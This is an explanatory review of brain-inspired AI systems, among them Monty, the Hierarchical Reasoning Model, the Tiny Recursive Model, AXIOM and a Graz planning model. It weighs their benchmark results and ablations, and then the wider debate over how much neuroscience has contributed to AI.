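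Monty's most striking advantage was in computation. The team estimated that training the pretrained transformer took 528 million times as many arithmetic operations as training Monty. Most of that difference comes from pretraining, during which the transformer processed 14 million pictures 90 times. The other transformer processed 1,078 pictures 75 times, or about a 15,600th as many, which implies that its training took about 34,000 times as many operations as Monty's. (The paper gives this ratio as "34,0000×", apparently with an extra zero.) An engineer who downloads a pretrained transformer has to do only the further training, 25 passes through the same 1,078 pictures, but that would still take roughly 11,000 times as much computation as training Monty.

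These are large advantages, but Monty is built to calculate how an object's coordinates change as the object turns, whereas a transformer has to learn this from pictures. Monty also starts a separate reference frame for every new object, so learning about a fork can't overwrite what it has stored about a mug. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty stored only about 4 million numbers, compared with the transformer's 86 million weights, and that an earlier model with a fixed capacity also resisted forgetting. Even so, any program that stores each object separately has some protection against forgetting. A pretrained network that stored a description of each view and matched new views against those descriptions would have been a stronger comparison.

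The comparison also left out the methods most like Monty's. Leadholm and colleagues say their work is closest to robotics, where programs have long tracked many possible positions at once and dropped the unlikely ones as they gather evidence. They name a 2014 robot system as the most similar, but did not test it on the same objects.

Their ablations tested how Monty moves and votes. Choosing movements to separate the leading candidates raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28, a small gain over a sensor that already followed the object's curves. The team did not replace the reference frames with another way of storing objects, so the tests don't show how much of Monty's success comes from the theory of columns and how much from ordinary three-dimensional geometry.

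The theory also covers far more than the tests did. It proposes that the cortex uses reference frames for abstract ideas, including mathematics, but Leadholm and colleagues tested only single, rigid objects in a simulator. They had not yet tested learning without labels, objects that move or change, or learning modules arranged in a hierarchy. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, from November 2026, proposes an addition inside each learning module and leaves voting unchanged.

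### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a brain-inspired system that attracted far more attention. A member of the Thousand Brains forum wrote in the thread *How Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Fit into the TBP?* that the model was closer to the Thousand Brains Project's idea of hierarchy than a stack of convolutional or transformer layers, but still fundamentally different.

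In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took three ideas from neuroscience: the brain processes information in a hierarchy, its higher areas work on longer timescales than its lower ones, and feedback lets it refine an answer repeatedly. Their model, HRM, has two modules made of ordinary transformer layers, one meant for slow, abstract planning and the other for fast, detailed work.

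1. **Fast updates.** The low-level module updates its state twice, using the puzzle, its own previous state and the high-level state, which doesn't change during this step.
2. **Slow update.** The high-level module updates its state once, using the result. This gives the low-level module a new context to work in.
3. **Second cycle.** Both steps happen again, making six updates in all. The network then reads its answer from the high-level state.
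4. **Outer loop.** The network feeds both states into another pass, up to a limit of 16. During training, the procedure corrects the weights after every pass, and a learned signal can stop the loop early.

Each module has four layers, so 16 passes of six updates are equivalent to 384 layers, although the model has only 27 million weights. Wang and colleagues argued that a plain recurrent network tends to settle too soon, after which further steps have no effect. In HRM, each slow update gives the fast module new input.

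HRM learns by a shortened form of backpropagation, in which the error travels back only through the last update of each module instead of through all six. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues considered it more biologically plausible because a brain is unlikely to store and replay its whole history of activity.

They tested HRM on hard Sudokus, on finding the shortest path through large mazes, and on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three examples of a grid before and after some change. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) lists HRM's results beside those of a later model, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).

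| Model | Weights | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, single pass | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini-high | not disclosed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 5 to 7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

*Share of puzzles solved, from Jolicoeur-Martineau. For TRM, each figure is for the better of two versions.*

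These scores were remarkable for such a small model, but the first descriptions overstated them. Wang and colleagues wrote in their summary that HRM was nearly perfect at complex Sudokus and mazes after training on only 1,000 examples. Its near-perfect Sudoku result came from training on 3.8 million puzzles. When trained on 1,000 puzzles and shuffled copies of each, it solved 55%. In Sapient Intelligence's launch announcement (2025), its founder, Guan Wang, went further and said that the model "actually thinks and reasons like a person".

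The comparison with language models was also uneven. HRM was trained separately for each kind of puzzle, while o3-mini was a general-purpose model. The single-pass transformer was a closer comparison because it had the same size and training data, but HRM could make up to 16 passes. HRM's advantage over the transformer could therefore have come from either its hierarchy or the repeated passes.

Wang and colleagues offered one piece of evidence that HRM resembles the brain. Activity in its high-level module varied along about 90 independent directions, compared with about 30 in the low-level module. In the mouse cortex, activity is also more varied in higher areas than in lower ones, with a ratio of about 2.25, compared with 3 in HRM. An untrained HRM showed no such difference, so training must have produced it. The team acknowledged that this was only a correlation and did not show that the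 difference helped HRM solve puzzles.

### ARC Prize's ablations of the hierarchy

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested HRM on puzzles it keeps off the internet and published the results on 15 August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which ARC Prize called impressive for a model of its size. It solved 2% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

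ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time.

To test the hierarchy's contribution, ARC Prize replaced HRM with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of weights and ran in the same outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, and matched it when each was limited to a single pass. ARC Prize had not tuned the transformer's settings, and HRM used more computation, so the hierarchy may not explain even the remaining gap.

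Allowing two passes through the outer loop instead of one during training raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. The loop mattered more in training than in use. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one.

HRM's training had included the worked examples, but not the answers, from the puzzles used to test it. ARC Prize trained another copy on those examples alone, without the 560 other tasks that Wang's team had used. That copy scored 31%, compared with 41% for the original, so most of HRM's score came from training on the test puzzles' worked examples.

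Wang and colleagues made 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured versions of each task. ARC Prize found that 300 versions per task worked almost as well, and that 30 gave a score within 4% of the best.

ARC Prize also pointed out a serious limitation. When HRM solves a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and a code number, not the puzzle's examples. It must learn during training which rule belongs to each number, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

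Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that supplying the examples directly had worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but that code numbers worked much better on the small ARC set. Their explanation answers the criticism of the code numbers but doesn't address the finding that the hierarchy made little difference.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montréal, thought HRM relied "a bit too heavily on uncertain biological arguments", which made it hard to tell which parts helped. In her plainer account of the two states, the high-level state is the current answer, and the low-level state is a scratchpad for working out how to improve it.

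Her replacement, TRM, uses one two-layer network for both jobs. The network updates the scratchpad six times and the answer once, then repeats this cycle. She also replaced HRM's shortened backpropagation with backpropagation through all seven updates in the last cycle. TRM beat HRM on every benchmark with at most about a quarter of the weights.

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
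| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortened backpropagation | 56.5% |
| Original HRM | 55.0% |

*Ablations of TRM, from Jolicoeur-Martineau.*

Fuller backpropagation had the largest effect, and it also made the model less like the brain. Separate fast and slow networks, as in HRM, lowered the score, but TRM lost more than 15 points without the two states. ARC Prize had found little benefit from the hierarchy, though it tested a different model on a different benchmark.

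ARC Prize later gave the TRM paper first place in its 2025 paper awards. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) attributed much of TRM's score on that benchmark to running the model on many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote.

### Are two speeds necessary?

Other researchers also concluded that repetition mattered more than hierarchy. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports analyses that support this. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained four alternatives on the same Sudokus. Two were transformers that repeatedly refined a single state. Both performed about as well as HRM, and one solved slightly more puzzles. The two networks without repeated refinement did much worse, and extra steps did not improve their answers.

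Rodrigues and Kang also altered HRM's internal states while it ran. On Sudoku, freezing the high-level state early lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, while freezing the low-level state had almost no effect, which fits the idea that the high-level state holds the developing answer. On mazes, the low-level state held the developing path. Replacing it with the low-level state from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, whereas replacing the high-level state mattered only near the end. The modules therefore didn't have the fixed roles of planner and worker that the brain analogy suggests. Mazes may also need little such planning, because HRM usually finds the path in the first few passes, according to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026).

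In November 2026, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda proposed an explanation in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* for why TRM needs two states. A simple version with one state solved more than 99% of its training Sudokus but only 52% to 57% of new ones, so it was memorising. They thought TRM's slowly changing answer state prevented memorising by limiting how quickly information could reach the output.

They built a model with one state whose 512 channels change at different speeds. At each step, every channel mixes its old value with the network's new output:

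new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × output

The fastest channel has a = 1 and keeps only the latest output. The slowest has a = 1/49 and retains 54% of an output's contribution after 30 more steps. The model reads its answer from the slower half of the channels. During training, the researchers varied the speeds at random so that the network could not depend on their exact values.

This model solved 3.8 percentage points more Sudokus than a retuned TRM and 8.4 points more puzzles in another pencil-puzzle set, and it matched TRM on mazes. It also beat TRM's published ARC-AGI scores by 5.4 and 0.5 points. The result revives part of HRM's original idea, since mixing fast and slow activity helped even though two modules were unnecessary. That mixture could also have come from sources other than the brain, since Glass and colleagues trace it to several earlier kinds of recurrent network.

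In May 2026 Sapient Intelligence released HRM-Text, a language model with one billion weights that uses the company's two-speed design. Sapient said the model was competitive after training on as little as a thousandth of the text that leading models need (Sapient Intelligence, 2026). According to *HRM-Text-1B*, the company trained it from scratch on structured public datasets. Carefully chosen data could account for some of the reduction in training text. A good test of the architecture would be to compare HRM-Text with a plain looped transformer trained on the same text with the same amount of computation.

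### AXIOM and learning from few interactions

AXIOM borrows from active inference, a theory in which the brain keeps a model of the world, updates it from prediction errors and chooses actions by predicting their results. *AXIOM* (2025) applies this to simple video games. The usual approach, deep reinforcement learning, often needs a great deal of play. AXIOM starts with some basic assumptions about objects, so it has less to learn. Its model of a game has three main parts:

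- One part divides the picture into objects and adds a new entry when an unfamiliar object appears.
- Another learns a small set of typical motions, such as falling, sliding and bouncing.
- The last learns how objects affect one another, including which actions and collisions lead to a reward.

For example, the last part can predict that a ball will switch from falling to bouncing when it reaches a paddle. AXIOM updates these parts one frame at a time using Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as evidence arrives.

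AXIOM's developers also created the benchmark, Gameworld 10k, which measures how well an agent plays after 10,000 interactions with a game. This is a sensible test of fast learning, and it suits a system with built-in assumptions that the screen contains separate objects with simple motions. It is less informative about how AXIOM would compare with a reinforcement-learning system after much longer training, or how it would perform on scenes that don't divide neatly into objects. To show that active inference caused a good score, researchers would also need to compare AXIOM with a reinforcement-learning system given the same assumptions about objects.

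### The Graz planning model

The generative cognitive map learner, published in July 2026, had more modest aims. Hui Lin, Wolfgang Maass and their colleagues developed it at Graz University of Technology with partners in China and Italy. They based it on research into the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, and described it in the preprint *Neural sampling from cognitive maps supports goal-directed planning and imagination*.

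The system extends an earlier model from *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* (Stöckl, Yang and Maass, 2024). The network learned to predict what it would observe after each action, using only local changes to its connections. This produced a cognitive map, an internal layout of situations and the actions that link them. The map indicated which actions led towards a distant goal, so the network could favour them.

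*新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法* (Liu, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes two more ideas that the new model takes from the brain. First, the model uses random activity to generate several possible plans and move gradually towards the goal, instead of calculating one complete answer at the start. Second, it breaks information and plans into reusable parts. It can plan again without retraining if circumstances change.

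The researchers tested it on three tasks: finding a route across a flat space, working out its position in abstract spaces with more dimensions, and assembling and taking apart block structures. They said it used far less energy than deep networks or large language models, but described the work as early and did not intend it to replace language models. TU Graz (2026) suggests robots and autonomous vehicles as possible uses because their energy supply is limited. For these uses, the most useful comparison would be with an ordinary planning program on the same small computer, since a language model uses most of its energy on abilities these machines don't need.

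### Where the systems had an advantage

Most of these systems aimed to learn from little data. Monty learned from 1,078 views of objects, HRM from 1,000 Sudokus and AXIOM from 10,000 interactions. Monty and HRM clearly beat deep networks that started from random weights and trained on the same data. But when data is short, mainstream researchers usually pretrain on other data first. When Monty's team pretrained the transformer they were comparing it with, the transformer caught up with Monty at naming objects, but not at estimating their rotation.

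General-purpose models have also overtaken the small puzzle solvers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a combination of three companies' models solved 94.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9% of ARC-AGI-2. The combination cost $11.40 per task on ARC-AGI-1 and $38.90 on ARC-AGI-2, while HRM cost under $2 per task on either. Small recursive models still have an advantage in size and cost, but only on puzzles they have trained for.

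Monty's resistance to forgetting is harder to match through pretraining, because the transformer that forgot had been pretrained. HTM's supporters had also emphasized continuous learning. Monty demonstrates it better than HTM's taxi forecasts did, because its task included 77 distinct things to remember. However, the transformer it was compared with used none of the standard methods for reducing forgetting.

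HRM is also an exception to the slow adoption of brain-inspired systems. Posts about it on X had over 4 million views, its code was public, and other researchers were testing and modifying it within months. They kept the repeated refinement but removed most of the brain-inspired features. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC Prize contest, which scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, used TRM as a component.

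## What neuroscience has given AI, and whether researchers expect more, 2016 to 2026

Neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about how much deep learning as a whole owes to the brain, as they did about HRM. The more of deep learning's main ideas came from neuroscience, the harder it is for laboratories to justify ignoring a source that has worked before.

### The case for borrowing from the brain

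The best-known case for borrowing from neuroscience comes from DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis has a doctorate in the field. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argued that a better understanding of the brain could help people build intelligent machines, and noted that the two fields had come to collaborate less. They cited convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and the replay of stored memories, among other examples of past borrowing. In *AI and Neuroscience*, a shorter version for the company's website, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) also credited new statistical methods and faster processors for AI's progress, but thought people often overlooked the ideas from neuroscience.

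Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors made a stronger claim in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), calling neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. They asked for more funding for basic research in NeuroAI, their term for work that joins the two fields. The newsletter article *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* lists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who criticized HTM in 2014, among the co-authors.

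Zador and colleagues also proposed the embodied Turing test as a goal. An artificial animal passes if it deals with the physical world as skilfully as the living one. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam. The researchers chose movement and perception because all animals share them and evolution has refined them for over 500 million years, whereas language and board games are mostly human specialities. The test would give brain-inspired systems a fairer chance than ImageNet does, but an ordinary deep network with enough practice in a simulator might pass it too. To credit neuroscience with a success, researchers would still need to remove the part borrowed from it and see whether performance fell.

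### Three borrowings checked against their history

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), Gershman examined several of the usual examples of neuroscience influencing AI and concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas had mostly passed from AI to neuroscience.

Convolutional networks are the standard example of what neuroscience has given AI. Kunihiko Fukushima based their forerunner, the neocognitron, on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex. Gershman found that the 1959 recordings contradict the idea of identical detectors at every position. The cells' receptive fields differed in shape and ranged in width from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. Some cells responded to only one eye and others to both. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also showed that receptive fields grow larger away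 from the centre of gaze.

Convolutional networks took their local patches and alternating layers from biology, but much of their practical benefit came from sharing weights across positions, which the cortex doesn't do. A detector that covers 5 by 5 pixels needs 25 weights, and the network can reuse them at all 576 positions where the detector fits on an MNIST digit. Separate detectors for each position would need 14,400 weights. Sharing weights also made backpropagation more accurate on ImageNet in the 2018 tests by Bartunov and colleagues.

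Reinforcement learning has a more tangled history. Its central method, temporal-difference learning, estimates how much reward will follow each situation. After every step, it changes the estimate by

α × (reward + γ × estimate for the new situation − estimate for the old situation)

where α is the step size and γ reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose a light has an estimate of 0.2 and a tone that follows it has 0.6. With γ at 1, α at 0.5 and no reward yet, the estimate for the light rises to 0.4. The part in brackets is a prediction error, though it concerns future reward instead of the next image.

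Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed temporal-difference learning, were also studying how animals learn to expect food after a signal. Gershman compares the model of animal learning they published in 1981 with another from 1990. Both used largely the same experiments, but only the later one used temporal-difference learning. Gershman argues that if the experiments had been enough to suggest the method, Sutton and Barto could have found it in 1981. They found it by working out exactly what problem a learner has to solve. The evidence linking the method to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, came in the 1990s. Neuroscience had little part in the solution, though psychology made a real contribution by giving Sutton and Barto a problem to think about.

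The third example, experience replay, was part of the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. The program stored past moments of play and trained on a random selection of them, so that it didn't learn only from what had just happened. Hassabis and colleagues connect this with the hippocampus, which reactivates patterns from recent experience during rest and sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay in 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats, to make better use of a learning program's experience. Later work has drawn on the biology more directly. The Picower Institute's *Biological intelligence artificial intelligence* describes an AI study that cited seven papers by two of the institute's neuroscientists, Matthew Wilson and Susumu Tonegawa.

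None of these histories shows that the brain was irrelevant. Even a vague hint can save years of searching, and nobody knows how many years Hubel and Wiesel's work saved engineers in the 1980s. The histories suggest that engineers started with a loose idea from neuroscience and kept only what worked, as Jolicoeur-Martineau did with HRM. Numenta and Vicarious tried to follow the brain much more closely.

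### Transformers and the argument that AI has moved on

*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, gives the opposing view. It accepts that AI took its most basic principle, storing information in the strengths of connections, from neuroscience. But it argues that the most important recent advance, the transformer, took AI further from the brain.

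Around 2014, recurrent networks looked like the best way to process speech and text, and their feedback connections had a clear parallel in the brain. Transformers dropped those connections. A transformer keeps no working memory between steps and processes an input that grows by a word each time. It also has no internal representation of time, so engineers label each word with its position. The name "attention" is misleading, according to the essay, because neuroscientists use the word for selecting information according to expectations or goals, which self-attention doesn't do. Most operations in a neural network multiply activities by fixed weights, but self-attention also multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be difficult for neurons to do.

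This is good evidence that a system can become very capable without closely copying the cortex, but weaker evidence about what to try next. The essay acknowledges that researchers are returning to recurrent designs, partly because transformers use so much energy, but adds that many of the new designs have no clear counterpart in the brain. HRM and TRM also brought back a kind of recurrence.

The essay's list of borrowings shows how easily people can find a biological origin for a method. It traces max pooling to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, but LeCun, Bengio and Hinton traced pooling to the complex cells of the visual cortex. It traces dropout, which switches off random units during training, to synapses that fail to transmit. When describing dropout in 2014, Hinton and his co-authors compared it instead to the way sexual reproduction mixes genes.

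### Counting citations between the fields

In October 2026 Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, published an analysis that used citations in scientific papers to trace how ideas move between neuroscience and AI. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Most of what neuroscience gets from AI is tools, and much of what it gives AI is classical concepts. Duarte thinks that recent AI owes "surprisingly little" of its machinery to neuroscience. He still wants the two fields to exchange more, because only the brain has fully general intelligence and its efficiency and flexibility remain unmatched.

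If AI researchers mostly cite classical neuroscience concepts, that is consistent with the slow spread of newer theories such as predictive coding and the Thousand Brains theory. But the citations don't show whether researchers considered those theories and rejected them or never read about them.

Two commentaries in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section disputed Duarte's reading. One emphasised that the absolute number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience is rising, and pointed out that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. Absolute numbers and shares can lead to opposite conclusions. If a field grows from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000 while its brain-inspired papers grow from 500 to 1,500, the number of brain-inspired papers triples but their share falls from 5% to 1.5%. The share is more relevant to what most AI researchers work on, though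 the number matters more to somebody looking for collaborators. The parallels with the brain are harder to weigh, because engineers can arrive at a similar design without borrowing it.

The other commentary argued that citations may underestimate the influence of neuroscience, and suggested following the people who carried ideas between the fields. Hassabis would be an obvious example. The origins of the computer also show how little a citation count can reveal. John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design had a chapter on whether the proposed machine was sufficiently like a brain, as Zador recounts in The Transmitter, and its only reference was to McCulloch and Pitts. A count would record that one link, but not that it mattered to von Neumann or that computers still turned out very unlike brains.

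Citation counts can also overstate influence, since a paper may cite a study of the hippocampus in its first paragraph and never use it again. The Picower Institute reports that more than 1,680 papers relevant to AI had cited its researchers' work by February 2020, but adds that this doesn't show how much they influenced AI compared with others.

Neuroscience also made only modest use of AI, at least until 2020. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, analysed 855,691 papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2020. Only 26,374 papers, about 3%, had AI terms in the title or abstract, and the AI methods tended to stay in the subfields that had produced them. By 2024, speakers at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence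 and Neuroscience* (2024) considered AI an essential tool for processing neuroscience data.

David Sussillo has worked in both AI and neuroscience, spending almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding a position at Stanford. The Transmitter's interview with him, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), presents AI as more likely to help neuroscience in the short term, but leaves open the possibility that neuroscience will contribute something new to AI in the long term.

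### Nobody knows which algorithm to copy

An engineer who wants to copy the cortex has to decide what it is doing. The evidence so far fits several theories, at most one of which can be a complete account of what the cortical layers do. In 2009 Dileep George and Jeff Hawkins used the anatomy of the cortex to support a circuit for the first HTM. In 2025 George and other colleagues used it to support a circuit for RCN, which represents objects differently. By then Hawkins had proposed that each column has its own reference frames, and supporters of predictive coding had assigned prediction errors to layers 2 and 3.

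Gershman thinks more recordings won't solve this by themselves, because researchers need a theory to know what to look for. Many of neuroscience's most useful theories came from other fields. Information theory, for example, came from the study of communication and inspired theories of how neurons encode signals efficiently. On this view, neuroscientists often need ideas from engineering to recognise the brain's principles at all, so telling AI researchers to extract those principles gets the order wrong.

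Neuroscientists don't agree on which details matter either. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* lists talks from a US government workshop on NeuroAI in November 2024. One speaker recommended computing with astrocytes, a type of brain cell other than neurons. Another recommended dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, and a third sought ideas from insects and mathematics.

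No theory clearly dominates the neuroscience literature. Senden (2026), in *The evolving landscape of neuroscience*, sorted about half a million papers into 175 groups by subject and found that the field relies more on specific mechanisms than on unifying theories. The Transmitter's *What a bird's-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience* lists brain scans of people at rest and the molecules involved in changing synapses in the hippocampus as two of the main intellectual hubs, and neither is a theory of what the cortex computes.

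### A test of predictive coding in the cortex

Predictive coding has the most direct experimental support of the theories behind these systems, but the evidence is ambiguous. Neurons often respond less when a picture repeats and more when it changes. This may be because they predicted the repetition, or simply because cells respond more weakly after responding to the same thing several times.

Experimenters can separate the two explanations by making the change predictable. Suppose an animal sees the sequence A-A-A-B many times and then sees A-A-A-A. If its neurons tire with repetition, they should respond strongly to the expected B and weakly to the unexpected fourth A. If they signal prediction errors, they should do the opposite.

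Researchers from Vanderbilt University, the Allen Institute and other laboratories ran an experiment of this kind on mice and monkeys, reported in the preprint *Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex* (Westerberg and colleagues, 2024). Sensory areas responded strongly to the predictable change, while responses to the surprising repetition appeared mainly in higher areas. This result counts against the standard version of predictive coding, in which errors start in the lower areas and travel up.

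A defender could reasonably reply that a low-level area predicts only from the last moment or two. After three As, it would predict another A and register B as an error, however often the whole sequence had occurred. But this makes a low-level prediction error hard to distinguish from neural fatigue, and it leaves engineers unsure whether every level of a hierarchy should predict, or only the upper ones.

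The result matters less for predictive coding networks that classify pictures. Their accuracy doesn't depend on whether the cortex works the same way, and most of them don't use their higher layers to predict the input. But a large part of the reason for preferring predictive coding to backpropagation is the claim that the brain already uses it, which is still unproven.

### Ordinary deep networks as models of the brain

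Deep networks have meanwhile become some of the best predictors of brain activity, although their designers weren't trying to model it. A typical comparison works like this:

1. **Show the same pictures.** An animal and a trained network both see a few thousand images, while researchers record the animal's neurons and the network's units.
2. **Fit.** For each neuron, a statistical program finds the weighted sum of units that best matches its responses to some of the images.
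3. **Predict.** The program uses the same weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images.
4. **Allow for noise.** A neuron responds a little differently each time it sees the same picture, and no model can predict that part. If 64% of the variation is repeatable and the model accounts for 32%, it has explained half of what it could.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that the better a network classified objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. Their best network explained about half of the predictable variation in those responses, though they had not trained it on brain recordings.

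This result weakens the argument that AI needs to copy more of the cortex. The network had no feedback, spikes or cortical columns, yet training it to recognise objects was enough to make its upper layers respond partly as the monkey's cortex did. The problem a system has to solve may shape its responses more than the details of its wiring. Gershman similarly expects that solutions to engineering problems will often turn out to be good models of the brain.

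But the resemblance has limits. Gershman cites a 2021 study in which recent models of the early visual cortex scored only slightly better than a network with random, untrained weights, and well below the highest possible score. An untrained network has learned nothing about objects, so much of its score must come from its architecture and from the fitting in step 2, which can find a useful combination among thousands of units. A high score also doesn't show how the brain learned its responses, and learning is where predictive coding and backpropagation differ.

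Some researchers want to use brain recordings to improve AI directly. *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* proposes comparing a network's activity with a person's brain activity, adjusting the layers that differ, and repeating this until the network matches the brain and behaves like a human. This method would not require a theory of the cortex. Gershman thinks brain data can serve as an additional benchmark but warns against reducing the brain to one number, because a system tuned to raise a score may not improve in any other way.

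The disagreement has sharpened with foundation models, large networks that researchers train on recordings from many brains. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work. An accurate but unexplained model of the cortex would be of limited use to an engineer, because it would be another deep network with no indication of which parts to copy.

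### Byrnes's argument for studying pieces of the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has argued for taking brain-like algorithms seriously even if they do worse than deep networks on every benchmark. He was discussing the cloned hidden Markov model, a sequence-learning method that George and colleagues developed at Vicarious. Like HTM sequence memory, it represents the same observation differently in different contexts. Byrnes expected it to do best at continuous learning in a changing environment, but would have been surprised to see it beat deep networks on any benchmark.

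Byrnes argues that the human brain can do everything people do, including inventing new technology, so anyone who understood its main algorithms well enough could build a machine with the same abilities. A correct account of part of those algorithms is therefore valuable, even if it is not useful alone, because it contributes to that understanding. This argument does not depend on the complaint by HTM's supporters that the benchmarks were unfair.

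The argument is sound up to a point, because a necessary part of a system may perform poorly by itself. But a mistaken part would also do poorly on every benchmark, so it is hard to tell the two apart before anyone has built the whole system.

One way to recognise a correct piece is to test whether it predicts something about the brain that rival theories don't, as in the experiment with A-A-A-B. George and colleagues have tried to test RCN this way by using it to explain visual illusions. But explaining known illusions is easier than predicting new ones, and other theories may explain the known ones too.

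Ablation is another possible test of whether a piece belongs in the system. If it does, adding it to the others should help and removing it should hurt. This test works only when the other pieces are already there. Ten candidate pieces can be combined in 1,024 ways, and a correct piece might show no benefit in most of them. Most of HRM's brain-inspired pieces failed such tests.

Gershman suggests looking for convergence, where engineers invent an algorithm for their own reasons and neuroscientists later find evidence of it in the brain. The clearest example is temporal-difference learning, which neuroscientists later linked to dopamine. Convergence is good evidence because the engineers weren't trying to match brain recordings. However, it can confirm only what engineers have already invented, so it gives them nothing new to adopt.

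In practice, supporters rely on benchmarks too, as George and colleagues did with RCN's 2017 results. Byrnes's argument is a good reason for some researchers to keep studying the cortex, especially if they can test their ideas on neurons, but it doesn't justify an engineer replacing a working network with an isolated piece.

### What surveys, hiring and funding show

No survey appears to have asked machine-learning researchers directly whether they expect brain-inspired architectures to succeed, or why they don't use them. *The State of Neuroscience* (2026) combined a survey with an analysis of nearly 350,000 abstracts, but the survey asked neuroscientists about their own field's priorities, training and future.

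In *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda*, a discussion of the proposal by Zador and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that 27 supporters don't disprove the claim that the approach is losing popularity. Another replied that these 27 included Meta's chief AI scientist and DeepMind staff, who could influence what large laboratories work on. They also disagreed about whether a survey of language-processing researchers showed a trend. Speakers at a Stanford panel also disagreed about how much neuroscience will inspire future AI, though they agreed that AI tools would greatly help neuroscience. Yamins, one of the panelists, said that models of the brain would be worth having even if AI no longer needed them for inspiration.

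AI companies hire neuroscientists. Semafor's *Now hiring neuroscientists for AI* reported in November 2025 on one who had researched decision-making in the brain at New York University before moving to Meta to work on the networks that recommend content. The job used the same research skills but didn't involve building a model of the brain. According to Semafor, neuroscience and the companies' interests overlap most in energy efficiency and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network.

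Energy has also become the main practical argument for borrowing more from neuroscience. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) point to the growing amounts of electricity and water that AI facilities consume. In The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, Zador adds data efficiency and flexibility as reasons. These goals are modest and testable, and a design could meet them without correctly describing how the cortex works.

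Funding for brain-inspired AI is hard to separate from funding for brain research. The idea has had wealthy backers, and Gershman lists US government programmes, neuromorphic projects at Intel and IBM, and research centres at Harvard, MIT and Cold Spring Harbor. But public support is unsteady. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) describes the mood at that summer's meeting of the BRAIN Initiative, the main US programme for brain-research tools, as "febrile", with funding fluctuating and AI advancing rapidly in science. Private donors are paying for a Stanford project to build a digital twin of the human brain, a model trained on brain scans that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Artificial intelligence* page reports doubts about the project's feasibility and scientific value.
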